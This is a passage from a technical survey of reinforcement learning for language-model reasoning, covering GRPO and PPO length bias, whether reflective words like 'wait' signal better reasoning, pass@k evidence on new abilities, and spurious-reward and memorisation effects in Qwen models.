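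Separate runs don't suggest a clear difference between PPO and GRPO. Developers reported a sudden change with GRPO in R1-Zero and with PPO in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. The word "wait" stayed nearly absent in zero-RL runs with either algorithm, and checking became more common with GRPO in Mistral-Small-24B and with PPO in Qwen-2.5-3B. GRPO divides by response length, which can make wrong answers longer and leave more room for reflective words, but popular PPO software also divides by length.

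Runs with the same algorithm can also differ widely. General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B and the Qwen3-4B model that Kou and colleagues trained started from the same base model and used GRPO, but one wrote "wait" about ten times as often as the other.

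## Do longer, more reflective answers show a new reasoning ability?

Longer, more reflective answers are not reliable evidence of a new reasoning ability, although many researchers took R1-Zero's as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught it a new way to reason. The usual GRPO objective can lengthen wrong answers even when the extra text is useless, and reflective answers are often no more accurate than others. R1-Zero's accuracy did rise a great deal, but most of the 2025 experiments suggest that training made models better at producing solutions they could already find occasionally. After some longer or more carefully designed runs, models solved problems that the starting model could not.

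### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

GRPO's token-level objective averages over the tokens in each response, so each token in a long response counts for less. Liu and colleagues showed that this biases training. Take the group of eight responses from earlier, with two correct and six wrong. Dividing each response's advantage by its length gives the weight on each token:

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, 500 tokens | Weight per token, 5,000 tokens |
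|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00346 | +0.000346 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00116 | −0.000116 |

Dividing by answer length favours shorter answers among correct ones and longer answers among wrong ones. Per token, a 500-token answer gets ten times the reward of a 5,000-token answer if both are correct, and ten times the penalty if both are wrong.

Suppose the policy has made a mistake and will end up wrong whether it stops at 500 tokens or writes "Wait" and continues to 5,000. Since neither choice is better, training should leave their probabilities unchanged on average. But when the loss is divided by response length, stopping gets the larger penalty, so "Wait" becomes more common without making the answer more accurate.

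Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the response's own length. Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using an answer matcher as the reward. In both runs, responses grew longer as the reward rose. GRPO's responses kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow excessively. On five maths tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, but only the length division is directly linked to response length.

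Responses still grew under Dr. GRPO, so the bias doesn't explain all of the extra length. R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH problems were about eight times as long as the base model's, and its wrong answers grew by nearly the same factor, from an average of 1,039 characters to 8,206. If the bias had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown more than correct ones. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero answered most of the problems correctly and its remaining mistakes were probably on harder ones. It also isn't clear that R1-Zero's training had this bias, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length.

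In practice, PPO code can have the same bias as GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations, and all five divided by response length, although PPO's original objective does not. They suspect that developers copied the division from pretraining code, where it causes no such bias because every block of text has the same number of tokens. One of the five was the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, so its growing responses don't show that responses would grow without the bias. PPO's usual KL penalty, when developers keep it, discourages long answers.

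Some developers have used the division to keep answers short. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter model. They left the division out at first to encourage longer answers, because without it long correct answers have more influence on the update. The answers later became repetitive and very long, so they restored it. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' argument, since the division shortens correct answers and lengthens wrong ones, and either effect can be larger. But between the two stages, Tang and colleagues also removed the KL penalty and fine-tuned the base model on shortened solutions, so the division was not the only thing that affected length.

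### Are longer and more reflective answers more accurate?

More reasoning helps only up to a point. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that each maths problem had a range of reasoning lengths at which DeepSeek-R1 was most accurate, and that accuracy fell substantially beyond it. The model often returned to ideas it had already examined. Long answers may be less accurate partly because a model keeps writing when it is stuck. But limiting the number of tokens made the model considerably cheaper to run and hardly changed its accuracy, so much of the extra text was unnecessary.

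Liu and colleagues tested whether R1-Zero was more accurate when it reflected. They chose questions on which at least one of eight responses showed reflection, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This is roughly the result to expect if reflection made no difference on average, although reflection could still have helped the model explore during training.

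Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) searched for expressions such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check" in responses to a visual maths test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already used them before reinforcement learning. MM-Eureka, a version trained with GRPO, used them almost twice as often. It scored higher than the original model on the whole test (28.4% against 24.9%), but its responses containing these expressions were less accurate (18.7% against 20.2%).

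The largest study of this kind is *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. It trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO and collected more than a million responses to maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour sliding-car puzzles. GPT-4o labelled about 6% of the responses as changing strategy partway through. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the responses that changed strategy were correct 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others.

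That gap greatly exaggerates any harm from changing strategy. About 83% of the small model's changes of strategy came from the Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy. On maths alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change of strategy and 32.7% without. Among responses to the same problem, the gap was only about 8 percentage points, so a large part of it came from the model changing strategy more often on hard problems. Even the remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy causes mistakes, because a model may change strategy when it has already made one. Changing strategy did not become an advantage later in training.

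### Experiments that add or remove reflection

Researchers can get around this problem by changing how much a model reflects and measuring the effect. In another experiment in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, the model answered each problem once and then again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 answers, the second pass corrected 50,574 that were wrong and changed 23,500 from right to wrong. On the crossword clues, accuracy rose by only 0.45 points. Prompting a model to reconsider can therefore help, even though the model's own changes of strategy usually accompanied worse answers. But the model also got a second attempt at each problem, so the gain may come from the extra computation as much as from the instruction's wording.

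*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features, to study an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's responses. It selected a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this feature raised the model's accuracy on the number puzzle Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%.

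Strengthening the feature also made the model check its work and backtrack more often, which helps in a puzzle that requires trying many combinations. According to a statistical model, about a fifth of the total effect came through such behaviours and the rest came directly from the feature. The experiment shows that strengthening a feature linked to expressions of surprise can improve reasoning, but doing so changed much more than word choice. The experiment also doesn't show that reinforcement learning works this way, because this model had learned its style by imitation.

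Kou and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing reflection markers such as "wait" barely reduced the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning, and a study in which most reflection after a first answer merely confirmed it. In their own training run, "wait" disappeared while accuracy almost doubled. But OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after an inserted error than after correct steps, so in some models the word carries information about mistakes.

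A model may also do some of its reasoning without writing it down. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* notes that its count could miss a change of approach that the model never put into words. The amount of reflection in a response is therefore an unreliable measure of reasoning.

### Can the base model solve the same problems with more attempts?

Another way to look for new ability is to count the problems a model can solve at all, regardless of the style of its answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. They argued that if training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model no matter how many attempts both get.

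Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Average accuracy (pass@1) rises from 2% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a $1 - 0.98^{256}$ = 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can solve only one of the two, so pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

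Yue and colleagues estimated pass@k by sampling $n$ responses to a problem, counting the number $c$ that were correct, and calculating

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ responses drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. They applied this to maths, code and visual reasoning, with Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than the trained one at 128 attempts.

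They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500:

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
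| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |

The PPO row comes from a comparison of six algorithms that used GRPO's scores at 150 steps. PPO and GRPO scored within two points of each other on every measure, so the choice between them made little difference to average accuracy or the range of problems the model could solve.

Pass@256 fell mainly after step 150. Until then, the trained models were about level with the base model on Omni-MATH and slightly ahead on MATH-500. The later decline may result more from the small training set than from reinforcement learning in general. At 128 questions per step, 450 steps go through the 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, average accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, which suggests that the policy was increasingly learning the training problems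 themselves.

Lucky guesses are another concern when a model gets many attempts. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. A base model gives more varied answers than a trained one, so it has more chances to guess correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that the model could guess without reasoning and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The base model had solved seven of these, five with at least one sound solution and one that they judged ambiguous. The trained model had solved six, four with a sound solution. Yue and colleagues found the same overall pattern on programming problems, where a random guess almost never passes all the tests.

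These runs seem to have mostly turned occasional successes into frequent ones. That is still valuable because a user typically gets one answer per question, and a base model that is right once in 100 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt. In the Omni-MATH experiment, there was still much room for this kind of improvement, since GRPO's pass@1 at 150 steps was 44 points below the base model's pass@256.

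Later work gives a similar result on easier problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved each of them within 64 random attempts. But its average accuracy on them was already 23.5%, so they are weak evidence about the limit of its ability. The paper also found that short training mostly improved formatting, but another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% even when the scoring ignored format.

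### Why does the range of solutions narrow?

Training can narrow the range of solutions because it reinforces what the policy already writes most often. Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, tracked the probabilities of candidate tokens during GRPO training and found that the most probable candidate gained probability while plausible alternatives lost it. If a correct response uses the most probable token at some point, training makes that token even more probable. If a wrong response uses a less probable token, training lowers that token's probability, and most of the lost probability goes to the token that was already most probable.

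If $p_v$ is the probability of candidate $v$ at some point in a solution, then $K$ attempts that reach this point will contain on average

$$\sum_v \big(1 - (1 - p_v)^K\big)$$

different next tokens. Suppose there are two ways to continue. If both have a probability of 0.5, a few attempts will almost certainly try each of them. If training reduces one to 0.001, there is only a 23% chance that any of 256 attempts will try it. A problem that needs the rarer continuation then looks unsolvable.

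Peng and colleagues changed the update to counteract this. For correct responses, their method spreads some of the reward over the few most probable candidate tokens, and for wrong responses it adds a penalty if the chosen token was the most probable one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised average pass@1 by 17.6 points and pass@256 by 4.1 points over the base model. With Qwen2.5-32B, it raised pass@1 by 19.6 points and pass@128 by 0.6. So reinforcement learning does not inevitably cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, although the gains are much smaller with many attempts than with one.

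### Training that went beyond the starting model

GRPO provides no learning signal on problems that the policy never solves, because every response in the group is wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems on which a model would have to learn something new. The paper trained a policy with small hints from a stronger model, and the policy could then solve more problems at large *k*. Part of the new ability may have come from the stronger model, as it does when developers fine-tune one model on another's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that such fine-tuning raised pass@k well above the base model's.

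ProRL (2025), a recipe from Nvidia, instead relied on much longer training, running a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what the model could solve mainly where the starting model was weak, such as on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. However, the varied training data makes it hard to tell how the model learned to solve them.

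*RL Grokking Recipe* used one narrow family of programming puzzles, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, made 128 attempts at each test puzzle and failed all 12,800. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved every test puzzle. Luck cannot explain this change. The result is the clearest counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, although it covers a single kind of puzzle and the model may have combined skills it already had.

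Results on ordinary maths are more modest. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) selected problems that base models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts, then gave trained versions the same number of attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a few of these problems. Models fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning did better, which suggests that the base models could learn the solutions but that reinforcement learning had failed to find them. Even a small improvement on such a test needs a control, because a base model might also solve some of the problems if it were tested again. If it solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, but a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,024.

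The trillion-parameter run by Tang and colleagues may explain why the studies disagree. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while the model kept getting more reliable. They call these phases discovery and sharpening. A study that compared models only during sharpening would find higher average accuracy but no newly solved problems. They also found that the trillion-parameter model learned from fewer samples and reached a higher level than a 104-billion-parameter model. However, this is a single run, and most of the evidence for the sceptical view comes from models at least 30 times smaller, so neither is a reliable guide to what happens at the other's scale.

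### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

If training mainly brings out abilities a model already has, the reward may not need to be accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of which had nothing to do with whether the answer was right, and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| What the reward was based on | Gain in percentage points |
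|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Format only | 13.8 |

For Qwen2.5-Math, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The misleading rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The paper traced part of the difference to how often Qwen2.5-Math writes Python code in its reasoning without running it. The share of its responses with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with rewards that carried no information about correctness.

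On average, random rewards shouldn't change a policy, because positive and negative advantages are equally likely for any token and cancel. *Spurious Rewards* attributes their effect to clipping. Suppose a token had probability 0.9 when the policy wrote it, and the clipping limit is 0.2. Increases would be clipped only above 1.08, which is impossible for a probability, but decreases would be clipped below 0.72. If other updates push the token below 0.72, negative advantages stop having any effect while positive ones still raise it. Clipping therefore favors tokens that are already very likely and strengthens the policy's existing habits, one of which was useful in Qwen's case. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced reliable gains.

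That can't fully explain the effect of rewards based on wrong answers, because those rewards aren't random. A response has to end in a readable answer to earn one, so the reward also trains the model to format its answers. Zhu and Kang's result supports this, because their model did about as well when rewarded for matching wrong stored answers as when rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

Qwen may also have seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, but for none in a newer set published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Memorisation and clipping may work together, since strengthening a model's most likely tokens would also make it better at repeating memorised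 solutions.

Qwen's sensitivity to prompts is another reason for caution. Adding four worked examples to the question lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five maths tests from 38.2% to 23.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data contained questions joined to their answers. They also trained the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter version with three different prompt formats. Its starting accuracy varied widely between formats, but with suitable training questions it reached about 40% each time. Part of the gain was therefore the recovery of ability the model already had.

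Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B, which had little maths ability to recover, only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After more pretraining on maths texts, the same method raised the model's average from 6.0% to 14.8%. So what a model learned before reinforcement learning can matter more than the details of the reward.

These findings matter for comparisons of rewards, many of which used only Qwen models. A large improvement over the untrained model doesn't show that a reward carries useful information, because a random reward might have produced much of it. Comparisons between two rewards are more robust, since both runs start from a model with the same habits and memorised problems, but the difference between a good reward and a poor one may look smaller than it would on another model. A run with random rewards or a format reward would show how much of the gain doesn't depend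 on the reward being tested. Testing a second model family on problems written after both models' release would show whether the ranking of the rewards holds outside Qwen.

Memorised problems also complicate the pass@k argument. A base model that was trained on a test problem may reproduce its solution in one of several hundred attempts, and this would count as an ability that existed before the reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 models for maths and reported base scores of over 96% on MATH-500 with 256 attempts. Their programming results are less vulnerable to this problem, because one of the tests used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, most of them too recent for Qwen2.5's pretraining data.
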